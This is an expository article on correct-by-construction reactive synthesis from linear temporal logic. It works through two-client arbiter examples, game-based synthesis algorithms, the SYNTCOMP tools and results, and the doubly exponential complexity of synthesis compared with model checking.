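# Correct-by-construction synthesis from specifications as an alternative to verifying systems after they are built

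## Building a correct system and checking a finished one

Correct-by-construction synthesis automatically builds a system from a specification, which is a precise statement, usually in logic, of what the system must and must not do. The construction method can only output systems that meet the specification, so in principle nobody has to check the result. In post hoc verification, the more familiar approach, engineers first build the system by any method and then try to prove that it meets its specification. Both approaches produce an implementation (a concrete circuit, program or controller) that people have some reason to trust.

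In *Correctness-by-Construction and Post-hoc Verification*, ter Beek, Hähnle and Schaefer (2016) use "correct by construction" more broadly, for any development that goes from specification to code in small refinement steps, ideally with tools that generate the code. Testing then serves to validate the process rather than to find bugs, although the libraries, compilers and hardware that the method does not cover can still contain bugs. They call post hoc verification "notoriously difficult to carry out", but they grant that it has an advantage when people write two models of a system independently and verify one against the other, because agreement is extra evidence that the models match the designers' intentions. Full synthesis lacks this cross-check because a person writes only the specification.

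### An arbiter for two clients

The standard small example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource, here a communication bus, between clients. Each client has a request signal (R1 or R2), which it switches on when it needs the bus, and the arbiter has a grant signal for each client (G1 and G2). Finkbeiner and Klein (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, specify the arbiter with three rules:

| Rule | In words | In temporal logic |
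|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | There are never two grants at once | □(¬G1 ∨ ¬G2) |
| Response 1 | Every request of client 1 eventually gets a grant | □(R1 → ◇G1) |
| Response 2 | Every request of client 2 eventually gets a grant | □(R2 → ◇G2) |

The arbiter is a reactive system, meaning it keeps reading inputs and giving outputs without end. Since it never gives a final answer, its specification has to describe infinite runs. The environment is everything that chooses the system's inputs, which here means the two clients. At each step of a run, the environment sets R1 and R2, and then the arbiter sets G1 and G2. The run is the endless record of all four signals.

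The right-hand column is in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "not", "and" and "or". □p ("always p") means that p holds now and at every later step. ◇p ("eventually p") means that p holds now or at some later step. ○p ("next p") means that p holds at the next step. p U q ("p until q") means that q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that. ◇p is short for true U p, and □p is short for ¬◇¬p, so only "next" and "until" are basic.

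Mutual exclusion is a safety property, and the two response rules are liveness properties. *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, by Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, explains that safety requires that something bad does not happen, and liveness that something good must eventually happen. *A Tableau Method for the Realizability and Synthesis of Reactive Safety Specifications* (2022) gives a more precise test for safety: every run that violates the property has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. Mutual exclusion meets this test because nothing that happens later can undo two simultaneous grants. The response rules do not meet it, because however long client 2 has waited, the grant could still come at the next step. The rules therefore allow a client to wait a million steps, though most designers who write "eventually" do not intend to allow this.

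The usual model of an implementation with finite memory is a Mealy machine. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state, and a rule that takes the current state and the current input and gives the output and the next state. Finkbeiner and Klein show two Mealy machines that obey the three rules. One of them answers every request carefully and issues a grant only when a request is open. The other is smaller and a little silly: it always grants the bus to somebody, starting with client 1, and changes over when the other client asks. Two states are enough for it:

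| State | Grant at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A (initial) | client 1 | B if client 2 is requesting, otherwise A |
| B | client 2 | A if client 1 is requesting, otherwise B |

If client 2 requests the bus while the machine is in state A, the machine moves to B and the grant follows one step later. A request from client 1 in state B works the same way. In *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Finkbeiner points out an even cruder solution, which ignores requests and grants the bus to the two clients in turn. None of the three rules ties a grant to an earlier request, so this arbiter is as correct as the one that responds to requests. A synthesis tool may return any arbiter that satisfies the rules. *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) reports that Strix, a synthesis tool, was given a high-level specification of mutual exclusion and produced a machine that satisfies the specification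 but is arguably not an efficient solution.

### Checking an arbiter that somebody has already built

Model checking automatically verifies a finished finite-state system, such as an arbiter designed by hand, by exploring all its behaviours. For LTL, the model checker negates the specification and builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that break at least one rule. For the arbiter, this automaton records any double grant. It also starts a separate branch whenever a request goes unanswered, and that branch ends when the grant arrives. The checker runs the automaton in lockstep with the arbiter over every possible input and searches the combined graph for an endless path on which a double grant has been recorded or a branch for an unanswered request continues forever. In the two-state machine above, every such branch ends after one step because the grant arrives in the next state.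 The search finds no violation, so the machine satisfies the specification.

When the arbiter is wrong, the checker returns a counterexample, a concrete run on which the arbiter breaks the specification. If the arbiter copies each request signal to the matching grant signal, the counterexample is one step long, in which both clients request the bus at once and both get it. If the arbiter always grants client 1, the counterexample is infinite, because client 2 requests the bus and then waits forever. A finite machine must eventually return to an earlier state, so the tool can print this infinite run by showing the loop. The engineer then repairs the design and runs the check again.

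### A rule that needs foresight

Synthesis starts with the specification alone, and some specifications have no implementation. The simplest case is a contradiction, such as requiring and forbidding a grant at the same step. A specification is satisfiable if at least one run meets it, and a contradictory specification is not even satisfiable.

Now suppose a designer wants the bus to be ready at the moment client 1 asks for it, and writes the rule that client 1 has the grant at exactly those steps that come just before one of its requests:

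□(G1 ↔ ○R1)

This rule is satisfiable. For example, a run meets it if client 1 requests the bus at every step and the arbiter grants it at every step. Every sequence of requests even has a matching sequence of grants, which is the requests moved one step earlier. But the arbiter has to decide each grant before the client makes its next request. If the arbiter grants the bus, the client can stay silent at the next step, and if it withholds the grant, the client can ask. Either way, the rule is broken by the second step. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, uses a rule of this kind and remarks that it "requires clairvoyance".

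A specification is realizable if some system meets it whatever the environment does. The difference from satisfiability lies in who chooses what, and in which order:

- satisfiable: there are inputs I and outputs O such that the pair (I, O) meets the specification;
- realizable: there is a causal rule f such that, for all inputs I, the pair (I, f(I)) meets the specification.

Drucker and Rabinovich (2025), in *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems*, call a rule "causal" if its output at step t depends only on the inputs up to step t. The arbiter that copies requests from the future is not causal. The three original arbiter rules are realizable because the two-state machine meets them. The LTL synthesis problem is to decide whether a specification is realizable and, if it is, to construct a Mealy machine that meets it.

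Researchers did not see this distinction at first. By Pnueli's account, Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson each studied synthesis from temporal logic around 1981, and both concluded that a specification is realizable exactly when it is satisfiable. The arbiters they obtained work only if the environment cooperates fully. Wolper later joined Abadi and Lamport in the paper on unrealizable specifications, which warns against "specifying the behavior of part of the universe outside the implementor's control". The foresight rule does this because it restricts when client 1 may ask, as well as what the arbiter may do.

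Designers can make the same mistake with sensible rules. In *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019) add to the arbiter an outside signal, a, that shows when the resource is open for access, and a rule that forbids all grants while a is off. Together with the response rules, this specification is satisfiable but unrealizable, because the environment can send one request and then keep a off forever. One repair is to assume □◇a, which means that a is on infinitely often. The arbiter then must meet its guarantees, the rules about its own behaviour, only in environments that satisfy the assumption. Kress-Gazit and Torfah justify the assumption by noting that an environment which never opens access is not necessarily realistic. If a real environment keeps a off forever, the proof does not cover the arbiter's behaviour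 there.

### Church's problem

The synthesis problem is older than temporal logic. The logician Alonzo Church posed it in 1957 at a summer institute on symbolic logic at Cornell University, and his paper, *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis*, appeared in the proceedings (Church, 1960). Given a requirement on a circuit, written in a suitable logic, the task is to find equations that represent a circuit meeting it, or else "to determine that there is no such circuit".

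Thomas (2007), in *Constructing Winning Strategies in Infinite Games*, presents the synthesis problem as a game. Player 1 chooses an input bit, player 2 answers with an output bit, and they repeat this forever. Player 2 wins if the two infinite sequences together meet the requirement. In Thomas's example, the requirement has three conditions. Whenever the input is 1, the output must be 1. The output must never be 0 twice in a row. If the input is 0 infinitely often, the output must also be 0 infinitely often. A strategy is a rule for choosing the next output from what has happened so far. Player 2 can win by answering 1 with 1, and 0 with the opposite of the previous output. This strategy only needs to remember the previous output, which is one bit, so a two-state machine can carry it out.

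Church did not require finite memory, as Drucker and Rabinovich note. Some requirements can't be met with it. If the output has to repeat every input bit twice, for instance, the backlog of bits still to be written grows without limit. The field settled on finite-state systems after 1969, when Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved the problem for specifications in monadic second-order logic, a logic of time steps and sets of time steps that can express everything LTL can. They proved that an algorithm can decide whether player 2 has a winning strategy and, if so, construct one that runs on a finite machine.

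### What engineers hoped to save

Vardi (2018), in *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis*, reports a frequent complaint that verification comes after a company has already put significant resources into a design and, since designs always contain errors, becomes one more part of debugging. The critics would rather use synthesis to produce a correct design from the specification in the first place. Pnueli opened his talk by asking why anyone should verify "if we can automatically synthesize a program which is correct by construction". In the vision Finkbeiner and Klein describe, a designer gives the requirements to a tool, learns early which of them conflict, and gets back an error-free prototype, so that coding and testing, the most expensive stages of development, are no longer needed.

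Edsger Dijkstra had argued for a similar approach, carried out by hand. In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* (1972), he objected to writing a program first and proving it correct later, because the proof then only adds to the programmer's burden. He wanted program and proof to "grow hand in hand", with the shape of the proof guiding the shape of the program. Some people had suggested that the intellectual effort of programming grows with the square of a program's length, but Dijkstra thought that with good use of abstraction it need not grow more than in proportion to length. His argument depended on programmers confining themselves to "intellectually manageable programs", a class he believed was still rich enough for any problem that an algorithm can solve.

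Scale is still a concern because a model checker has to account for every state that a system can reach, and each extra bit of memory can double the number of states. The two-state arbiter needs one bit, while a controller with forty bits can have about a trillion states. Clever encodings often let the checker avoid visiting states one at a time, but not always. More capable systems tend to have more memory, more kinds of input and longer specifications, so the check may take more computation just as more comes to depend on it. This is also a concern for Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that seeks proofs of safety for AI systems. Synthesis seems to avoid this growing computation by removing the check altogether.

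However, the work that synthesis saves on verification could reappear elsewhere. Somebody has to write the specification, and if they leave out a rule, the result can be a system like the arbiter that ignores its clients. The synthesis algorithm then has to search for a system that meets the specification, which for LTL takes doubly exponential time in the specification's length in the worst case. Experts can shorten the search by supplying a template, a fixed program or plan structure with gaps, but they first have to build it and prove it correct for every permitted way of filling the gaps. They can instead use a restricted specification language with a faster algorithm, but then they have to check the finished system against any requirement the language cannot express.

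## How a temporal-logic specification is turned into a controller

The classical method for LTL synthesis turns a formula into a machine through a series of intermediate objects. Its input is the formula and a list of which signals the environment controls and which the system controls. This list can determine whether a controller exists. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) gives the example of a grant that comes exactly one step after each request, written □(R1 ↔ ○G1) for client 1. A system that controls G1 can meet this rule by remembering one bit. If the system instead controls R1 and the environment controls G1, no system can meet the rule, because it would have to predict the environment's next value of G1.

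| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Why the step is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | LTL formula | Nondeterministic Büchi automaton | An automaton can follow a run one step at a time |
| Determinize | Nondeterministic Büchi automaton | Deterministic parity automaton | The moves made so far must fix the position in the game |
| Split the moves | Deterministic automaton and list of signals | Two-player game | The environment and the system choose different signals |
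| Solve | Game | Winning region and strategy | This decides whether the specification is realizable |
| Extract | Strategy | Mealy machine or circuit | Engineers need something they can build |

### From formula to automaton

An automaton is a finite graph that reads a run. At each step, it moves along an arrow whose label matches the current signals. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if it can visit accepting states infinitely often while reading it. In a nondeterministic automaton, several arrows may match the same signals, and at least one way of choosing among them must meet this condition. Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*, credit Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper with a 1984 construction that builds such an automaton from any LTL formula in exponential time. Here the automaton accepts the runs that satisfy the specification, whereas the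 model checker described earlier uses an automaton for the runs that break it.

Each state of the automaton represents the requirements that remain to be met. For example, if client 1 requests the bus and gets no grant, the automaton moves to a state in which the three arbiter rules still apply and ◇G1 must also hold.

The automaton for the three plain rules never needs a choice of arrows, but the one for the arbiter with the access signal a does. That arbiter must obey its rules only if a is on infinitely often, so a run satisfies the specification if the arbiter keeps all its guarantees or if a eventually stays off. To cover the second case, the automaton can jump at any step to an accepting state where it can remain only while a is off. If a goes off for good, a jump after that point works, but if a keeps coming back on, every jump leads to a dead end.

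### Why the automaton must be deterministic

These jumps cause no problems in model checking, because the checker can search complete runs and pick the right moment to jump afterwards. In a game, a player has to decide when to jump before the rest of the run exists.

Suppose the system makes this decision. The environment can then request the bus for client 1 and keep a off until the system jumps. If the system never jumps, client 1 never gets a legal grant and the system loses. If the system jumps, the environment switches a on, the automaton reaches its dead end, and the system loses. Yet the specification is realizable, since an arbiter can serve the waiting clients whenever a is on. The board therefore gives the wrong answer. Letting the environment decide would not help, because it could always pick a bad moment.

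In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the combination of signals determine exactly one transition. As Finkbeiner explains, each sequence of choices by the two players must result in a unique play.

Tracking every state that the nondeterministic automaton could be in removes the guesses for finite words, but this method fails for infinite runs. Suppose a alternates between off and on. Each time it is off, a new jump reaches the accepting state, and one step later that jump fails. The set of possible states contains an accepting state infinitely often, even though every jump fails. A correct construction must also record how the possible states descend from earlier ones. Robert McNaughton proved in 1966 that a deterministic automaton always exists if it may use a stronger acceptance condition than Büchi's. Shmuel Safra gave an essentially optimal construction in 1988, and Nir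 Piterman later adapted it to produce parity automata directly.

The stronger condition is necessary because no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs in which a is eventually off forever. Suppose one did. If a stays off, the automaton must eventually visit an accepting state. If a then turns on for one step and stays off again, the automaton must eventually make another accepting visit. Repeating this forever produces a run with infinitely many accepting visits in which a is on infinitely often, so the automaton accepts a run it should reject.

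A parity automaton gives each state a number, its colour, and accepts a run if the smallest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. The colours can equally well belong to steps, which is easier here. For the arbiter with the access signal, three colours are enough:

- colour 0: the client that has waited longest gets the bus, or nobody is waiting;
- colour 1: neither of these holds, and a is on;
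- colour 2: neither of these holds, and a is off.

If every client is eventually served, colour 0 occurs infinitely often and the automaton accepts. If some client waits forever, colour 0 eventually stops occurring. The smallest recurring colour is 1 if a turns on infinitely often, which means the arbiter has failed. It is 2 if a eventually stays off, which means the environment has broken the assumption. After a forbidden grant, the automaton moves to a state from which only colours 1 and 2 can occur.

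### The arbiter as a board game

The original arbiter has no access signal, so colours 0 and 1 are enough. Its automaton has to track which clients are waiting and in what order. The queue can be [ ] (empty), [1], [2], [1, 2] or [2, 1], with the client that has waited longest listed first.

To make a game, each step of the automaton becomes two moves. First the environment chooses the requests, and each client that asks and is not already waiting joins the back of the queue (client 1 goes first if both join together). Then the system chooses the grants, and a client that gets the bus leaves the queue. The table gives the queue that results from each of the system's moves, with the colour of the step:

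| Queue when the system moves | Grant client 1 | Grant client 2 | Grant nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | [ ], colour 0 | [ ], colour 0 | [ ], colour 0 |
| [1] | [ ], colour 0 | [1], colour 1 | [1], colour 1 |
| [2] | [2], colour 1 | [ ], colour 0 | [2], colour 1 |
| [1, 2] | [2], colour 0 | [1], colour 1 | [1, 2], colour 1 |
| [2, 1] | [2], colour 1 | [1], colour 0 | [2, 1], colour 1 |

Granting both clients at once leads to a lost position, after which every step has colour 1. The board has eleven positions: five queues at which the environment moves, five at which the system moves, and the lost position. The system wins a play if colour 0 occurs infinitely often.

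Whether a specification is realizable can depend on which player moves first. The environment moves first in the game that Jacobs and colleagues define, as it does here, while the system moves first in Finkbeiner's version. Both versions allow a correct arbiter, but a rule that client 1 must get the bus at exactly the steps when it asks, □(G1 ↔ R1), is realizable only if the environment moves first.

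### Solving the game

The winning region is the set of positions from which the system can win whatever the environment does. For the arbiter, a solver can find this region by repeated deletion. In each pass, it keeps a position only if the system can force a step of colour 0 from there, now or later, that leads to a position the solver has also kept. The solver stops when a pass deletes nothing.

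The solver deletes the lost position in the first round. At every other position where the system moves, it can make a move of colour 0 by granting the bus to the client at the front of the queue or, if the queue is empty, by doing anything except a double grant. These moves lead back to one of the five queues, as does every request by the environment. The solver therefore deletes nothing more, and the winning region consists of ten of the eleven positions. It includes the starting position, the empty queue, so the specification is realizable. With more than two colours, solvers nest calculations of this kind.

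Finkbeiner and Klein point out that a player who can win a parity game at all can win it with a memoryless strategy, one that depends only on the current position. This makes the search for a controller finite, even though plays are infinite.

On the arbiter board, a system with a memoryless strategy has to serve the client at the front of the queue, and it can choose only what to do when nobody is waiting. If client 1 is alone in the queue and the system does not serve it, the system will do the same every time that queue occurs, and client 1 may wait forever. If both clients are waiting and the system serves the later arrival, that client can ask again immediately each time and keep the other waiting forever.

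### Two correct arbiters

Suppose the system grants nothing when nobody is waiting. At most one client is still waiting after each grant, so a Mealy machine needs only three states, for the queues [ ], [1] and [2]. To turn it into a circuit, a tool represents the states with memory bits. Here W1 can mean that client 1 is still waiting from an earlier step, and W2 the same for client 2. Both start switched off, and four equations describe the whole circuit:

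- G1 = (W1 ∨ R1) ∧ ¬W2
- G2 = (W2 ∨ R2) ∧ ¬G1
- next W1 = R1 ∧ W2
- next W2 = (W2 ∨ R2) ∧ G1

For example, if both clients request the bus at the start, the first equation grants it to client 1, the second withholds it from client 2, and the last switches W2 on. At the next step, W2 blocks client 1, and client 2 gets the bus. Church asked for equations of this kind in 1957.

The alternating arbiter that Finkbeiner describes also wins this game. It needs one bit, T, which flips at every step, with G1 = ¬T and G2 = T. Each client gets the bus every second step, so the client at the front of the queue never waits long and colour 0 keeps occurring.

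However, a tool that looks for a memoryless strategy on the board above can't find this arbiter. When only client 2 is waiting, the alternating arbiter sometimes grants the bus to client 1 and sometimes to client 2, so it needs memory beyond the position. Memoryless strategies are enough to decide whether a controller exists, but they may not give the smallest one. Finkbeiner and Klein note that the game-based algorithm can produce larger implementations than necessary, and contrast it with bounded synthesis, which searches directly for a machine with a given number of states.

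The two arbiters have the same longest wait, one step, but they differ in ways a designer may well care about. The queue arbiter serves a lone client immediately and never grants the bus to a client that has not requested it. The alternating arbiter makes a lone client wait half the time, and it keeps granting the bus when no client has requested it.

Since both satisfy the three rules, a designer who wants the queue arbiter has to say so. One rule can forbid grants to client 1 before its first request:

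(¬G1 U R1) ∨ □¬G1

A second rule applies the same restriction after every grant:

□(G1 → ○((¬G1 U R1) ∨ □¬G1))

Together with matching rules for client 2, these rules exclude the alternating arbiter and allow the queue arbiter. The specification has grown from three rules to seven. Synthesis requires no new manual verification, but the designer first had to notice or foresee the unwanted behaviour.

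### What comes back when no controller exists

If the starting position is outside the system's winning region, the environment has a winning strategy. This strategy is itself a machine, which takes the system's outputs and produces the system's inputs.

The arbiter with the access signal becomes unrealizable without the assumption that a is on infinitely often. In the first round of deletion, the solver keeps some positions where the system is about to move, because a is on and the system can serve the client at the front. But the environment can always request the bus and switch a off on its next move, so the solver deletes every position where the environment moves. In the second round, it deletes the remaining positions, since every move from them leads to a deleted position. The environment can win with a memoryless machine that always keeps R1 on and a off.

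To defeat the foresight rule, □(G1 ↔ ○R1), the environment must react to the arbiter. Its winning machine stores the last value of G1 and then sets R1 to the opposite. A model checker's counterexample concerns one particular system, but this machine defeats every possible arbiter, which proves that the specification has to change. The designer still has to work out which rule to drop or which assumption to add.

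Environment strategies have been a side issue in many tools. Křetínský and colleagues trace this to the field's annual competition, which evaluates solutions only for realizable specifications. Their tool also returns environment strategies, as Mealy machines or circuits. Other programs already use the tool to synthesize systems with infinitely many states. They try a simplified version of the problem, and if the environment wins, they use its strategy to find where the simplification was too crude.

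### Strix, ltlsynt and SemML

The textbook pipeline builds the complete automaton before it solves the game. This is often impractical because the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Jacobs and colleagues report that when the competition's organizers tried in 2020 to convert its LTL problems into parity automata for a separate track, few conversions succeeded. Those that did produced small automata and yielded 121 problems.

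Strix, SemML and ltlsynt are symbolic tools, which compute their answers with exact logical algorithms. Strix and SemML avoid much of the work by building the automaton and solving the game at the same time. They explore part of the game and test whether that part already decides the winner. In the queue arbiter, for example, only three of the five queues occur at the start of a step under its strategy, so a solver that tried the right moves first would not need to explore the other two.

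Newer translations from LTL make this partial exploration easier. They label each state with the formulas still to be satisfied and some information about acceptance, so a tool can compute a state's successors from its label without building the rest of the automaton. For the arbiter, states [1, 2] and [2, 1] leave the same formulas to satisfy, the original rules together with ◇G1 and ◇G2, and differ only in the order of waiting.

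SemML uses machine learning to decide where to explore next. Its models use features of the labels to predict which choices are likely to win. Křetínský and colleagues trained them on synthetic data only. A bad prediction slows synthesis but doesn't weaken the correctness guarantee, because the game solver still has to establish that the strategy wins.

ltlsynt belongs to Spot, a software library for automata. It relies on highly optimized automaton constructions and on shortcuts, such as checking first whether an obvious strategy exists.

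The last stage takes more engineering than the theory suggests. SemML's solver returns a set of allowed choices at each position rather than a single one, much as the arbiter may do several things when nobody is waiting. SemML uses this freedom to look for states it can merge. It then assigns bit patterns to the remaining states, derives the circuit, simplifies it in several ways, and returns the smallest result.

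Křetínský and colleagues ran the tools on 1,585 problems from the 2025 competition, with 30 minutes for each problem. The numbers of problems solved were:

| Tool | Deciding realizability | Producing a Mealy machine | Producing a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| First version of SemML | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

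These results come from the SemML developers' own runs, not a competition. ltlsynt decided 106 more problems than it could finish in the circuit test, which suggests that extracting a usable controller adds real work beyond solving the game. Every tool solved 924 of the problems in under ten seconds, and no tool solved another 128 within the limit. Only a few hundred problems separate the tools, so a lead of a few dozen is larger than it looks.

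### SYNTCOMP

SYNTCOMP, the synthesis competition, has taken place every year since 2014 alongside CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification. Its organizers maintain a public library of problems from participants, published research and automatic generators. The LTL problems include hardware components, parts of games for programmable chips, and a version of tic-tac-toe that never ends. Many belong to families with an adjustable size. *Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) shows one such problem, a detector that must signal when all its clients have finished. The library has this detector in ten sizes, the largest with 27 clients. The organizers add larger sizes when the existing ones become too easy.

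In 2025, ltlsynt won the LTL synthesis track by solving 1,297 of 1,586 problems (82%), and SemML came second with 1,295. Schmitt and colleagues, who report these figures, give the limits per problem as 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory. Křetínský and colleagues give the time limit as 30 minutes; the rules for 2018 to 2021 allowed 60. A gap of two problems is weak evidence that ltlsynt is the better tool, especially since Křetínský and colleagues report that new problems in the 2025 set triggered an easily fixed crash in SemML. Strix had won the LTL tracks every year from its publication in 2018 until it stopped taking part in 2023. Schmitt and colleagues also found that language models paired with a model checker solved more of the 2025 problems than either symbolic tool. These figures are one edition old, as the SYNT (2026) workshop programme lists a presentation of the 2026 competition results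 on 25 July 2026.

The organizers of Jacobs and colleagues' synthesis competition run a model checker on every controller that a tool submits and allow no erroneous results, even though Jacobs and colleagues write that a synthesized system "does not need to be tested nor verified for correctness". If a controller is too large to check in reasonable time, the organizers assume that it is correct, which has happened only a handful of times. Checking is sensible because the correctness theorem is about the algorithm, and the large program that implements it may have bugs. The developers of SemML likewise wrote their own model checker to validate its output. In practice, then, synthesized controllers are still checked after they are built, which is mostly feasible at the sizes in the competition.

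The competition does not require tools that answer "unrealizable" to supply the environment's strategy, so there is no machine to check. The organizers have recorded the correct answer for 877 of the 1,586 problems in the 2025 set (458 realizable and 419 unrealizable).

SYNTCOMP also ranks tools by the size of their circuits, measured as the number of memory bits plus logic gates. By the formula that Křetínský and colleagues give, a circuit of size s earns 2 − log₁₀((s + 1)/(r + 1)) points, where r is the size of the best known solution. The alternating arbiter would earn the full 2 points, since it has one memory bit and no gates (the competition's circuit format does not count inverters). The queue arbiter needs two memory bits and six gates when built from the equations above, so it would earn about 1.35. A designer would probably choose the queue arbiter, but the score depends only on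 size once a circuit satisfies the written rules.

A high success rate on these problems is also weak evidence that a tool can handle industrial designs. *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, documents a 2025 seminar on such competitions. Panellists there warned that problem sets across the field often come from areas where current tools already do well, and that reusing these sets encourages developers to tune their tools to them. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that, by the time of their report, industry had adopted model checking but not reactive synthesis.

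## The doubly exponential worst case, and whether verification is really cheaper

The leading tools in the 2025 competition solved most of their problems within the time limit, but no tool can be fast on every specification. In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner gave an algorithm for LTL synthesis that takes doubly exponential time. Vardi credits Rosner with proving in 1990 that every algorithm must take about that long on some specifications. LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that it belongs to the class 2EXPTIME and that every other problem in the class translates into it efficiently. The class contains the problems that a computer can solve in time 2^(2^p(n)), where n is the length of the input and p is a polynomial.

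LTL model checking is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input. A computer with that much memory either finishes within exponential time or repeats itself forever, so every problem in PSPACE has a single exponential algorithm. A basic theorem of complexity theory rules out such an algorithm for any 2EXPTIME-complete problem, such as LTL synthesis. The gap between synthesis and model checking is therefore proved and doesn't depend on an open question such as whether P equals NP.

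In 1989 a doubly exponential algorithm was an improvement over earlier methods, which started from monadic second-order logic, where no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the running time. Finkbeiner recalls that Larry Stockmeyer, in his 1974 thesis, called any attempt to find an efficient algorithm for translating that logic into automata "foredoomed".

### Where the two exponents come from

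The first exponent comes from translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton. Each state of the automaton is a set of subformulas that the rest of the run must satisfy. A formula with n subformulas has 2^n such sets, so 20 subformulas can give about a million states.

Making the automaton deterministic adds the second exponent, because the new automaton must track sets of the old one's states. For an automaton with N states, Safra's construction needs up to about 2^(N log N) states, and N may itself be about 2^n. This growth also occurs in practice. Vardi cites a 2005 experiment in which a nondeterministic automaton with 9 states became a deterministic one with 1,059,057 states.

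Solving the game keeps the total time doubly exponential. Older algorithms take time exponential in the number of colours, but there are only about 2^n colours, and raising 2^(2^n) to the power 2^n gives 2^(2^(2n)).

A model checker stops after the first translation because it doesn't need a deterministic automaton. It doesn't have to store the nondeterministic one either, because it can write down a state in about n bits, compute its successors as needed, and look for a bad loop while keeping only a few states in memory. The search can still take exponential time in the length of the formula.

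These steps show that doubly exponential time is enough. Khalimov (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis: Branching Logics and Parameterized Systems*, outlines why it is also necessary. The proof uses an alternating Turing machine, an abstract computer that at some points needs only one continuation to succeed in order to accept its input, and at others needs all of them to. If its tape may be exponentially long, deciding whether it accepts an input is 2EXPTIME-complete. For any such machine and input, there is an LTL specification that is realizable exactly when the machine accepts. The specification makes the system write out the machine's successive configurations until every branch accepts, and "or" in the formula lets the system choose a continuation wherever one success is enough. A fast synthesis algorithm would therefore solve a problem that has no fast algorithm. The proof applies even if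 the tool only has to decide whether a specification is realizable, without producing a controller.

### A short formula that needs four billion states

A different example shows how large the controller itself can become. Suppose the environment sends a series of n-bit words and then announces one last word. The controller must then signal whether that word came earlier.

The environment sets three signals: b carries the bits, m marks the step before an ordinary word, and e marks the step before the last word. The controller sets y. For two-bit words the main rule is:

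◇(e ∧ ○○○y) ↔ ◇(m ∧ (○b ↔ ◇(e ∧ ○b)) ∧ (○○b ↔ ◇(e ∧ ○○b)))

The left side holds if the controller switches y on just after the last word. The right side holds if some earlier word has the same first and second bits as the last one. The specification also assumes that the environment sends words without gaps between them, sends e exactly once, and sends no word after the last. These assumptions add length only in proportion to n, but comparing bit i takes 2i "next" operators. That makes n(n + 1) for the whole word, so the formula grows roughly as n squared.

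The controller has to store the set of words it has received, because any word could come last. There are 2^n possible words and therefore 2^(2^n) possible sets. If a controller had fewer states than that, two different sets would leave it in the same state. The environment could then send a last word that is in one set but not the other, and the controller would give the same answer in both cases, so one answer would be wrong.

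| Word length n | "Next" operators needed to compare the words | Fewest possible states | Memory bits for the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 256 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 65,536 | 16 |
| 5 | 30 | 4,294,967,296 | 32 |
| 20 | 420 | a number with 315,653 digits | 1,048,576 |

The last column shows how a circuit can do the same job by keeping one memory bit for each possible word and switching that bit on when the word arrives. For 20-bit words this takes only 128 kilobytes of memory, even though there are too many states to list.

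Because this formula grows as n squared, the number of states is doubly exponential only in the square root of its length. Another version gives every bit position its own signals, which avoids long chains of "next" operators. Its length grows only in proportion to n, so the number of states is doubly exponential in the length itself. Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) computed the smallest deterministic automata for this version. They found 12 states for n = 1, 82 for n = 2 and 2,240 for n = 3, and ran out of memory at n = 4. These counts are higher than 2^(2^n) because the automata must also check the format.

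*Bounded Cycle Synthesis* (2016) proves a similar bound for controllers. For some specifications of length proportional to n, every correct machine must contain a loop whose length is doubly exponential in n, even when the specifications use only "next", "always" and "eventually".

### Is the comparison fair?

Finkbeiner and Klein question whether it is fair to compare 2EXPTIME with PSPACE, since both are measured against the size of the input. A model checker's input includes the finished system, so a long check of a huge system can still be short relative to its input. A synthesis tool's input is only the formula, so the measurement ignores the size of the system it produces. In the example with five-bit words, a model checker that visits states one at a time would also have to visit more than four billion of them. Vardi makes the same argument about human designers. Since some specifications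 have no small solution, "hand design cannot do better in the worst case".

This is right about the number of states, but engineers rarely build a system state by state. Fearnley, Peled and Schewe (2012), in *Synthesis of Succinct Systems*, call the usual measure biased because a program or circuit can be exponentially smaller than its list of states. A designer who builds the word detector by hand with 32 memory bits never has to enumerate its four billion states, and with a clever encoding a model checker may not have to either.

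A program can search for a small circuit by model-checking every circuit of a given size, reusing the same memory each time. Finding a small circuit therefore takes little more memory than checking one, which supports Finkbeiner and Klein's argument. But it can take vastly more time, because there are so many candidates.

Fearnley and colleagues use this procedure to show that compact solutions probably don't always exist. If every realizable LTL specification had a program of at most exponential size, the procedure would solve LTL synthesis with exponential memory. Exponential memory would then be as powerful as doubly exponential time, which would surprise most complexity theorists. Doubly exponentially many states fit into exponentially many bits, so the part that may have no compact form is the rule for updating those bits.

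However, proving that some family of LTL formulas needs larger programs would also prove that PSPACE differs from EXPTIME, a famously difficult open problem. Fearnley and colleagues infer from a similar result for CTL, another temporal logic, that the formulas people write in practice may well have small solutions. This is weak evidence, because formulas that need large programs could be common even if nobody can prove that they need them.

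Even when a small controller exists, it can be hard to find, although each candidate is quick to check. A Mealy machine for the two-client arbiter with k states has 4k table entries, one for each state and combination of requests. Each entry has 4k possible values, one for each next state and combination of grants. There are therefore (4k)^(4k) possible machines, which is 256 with one state, about 17 million with two, and nearly 9 trillion with three.

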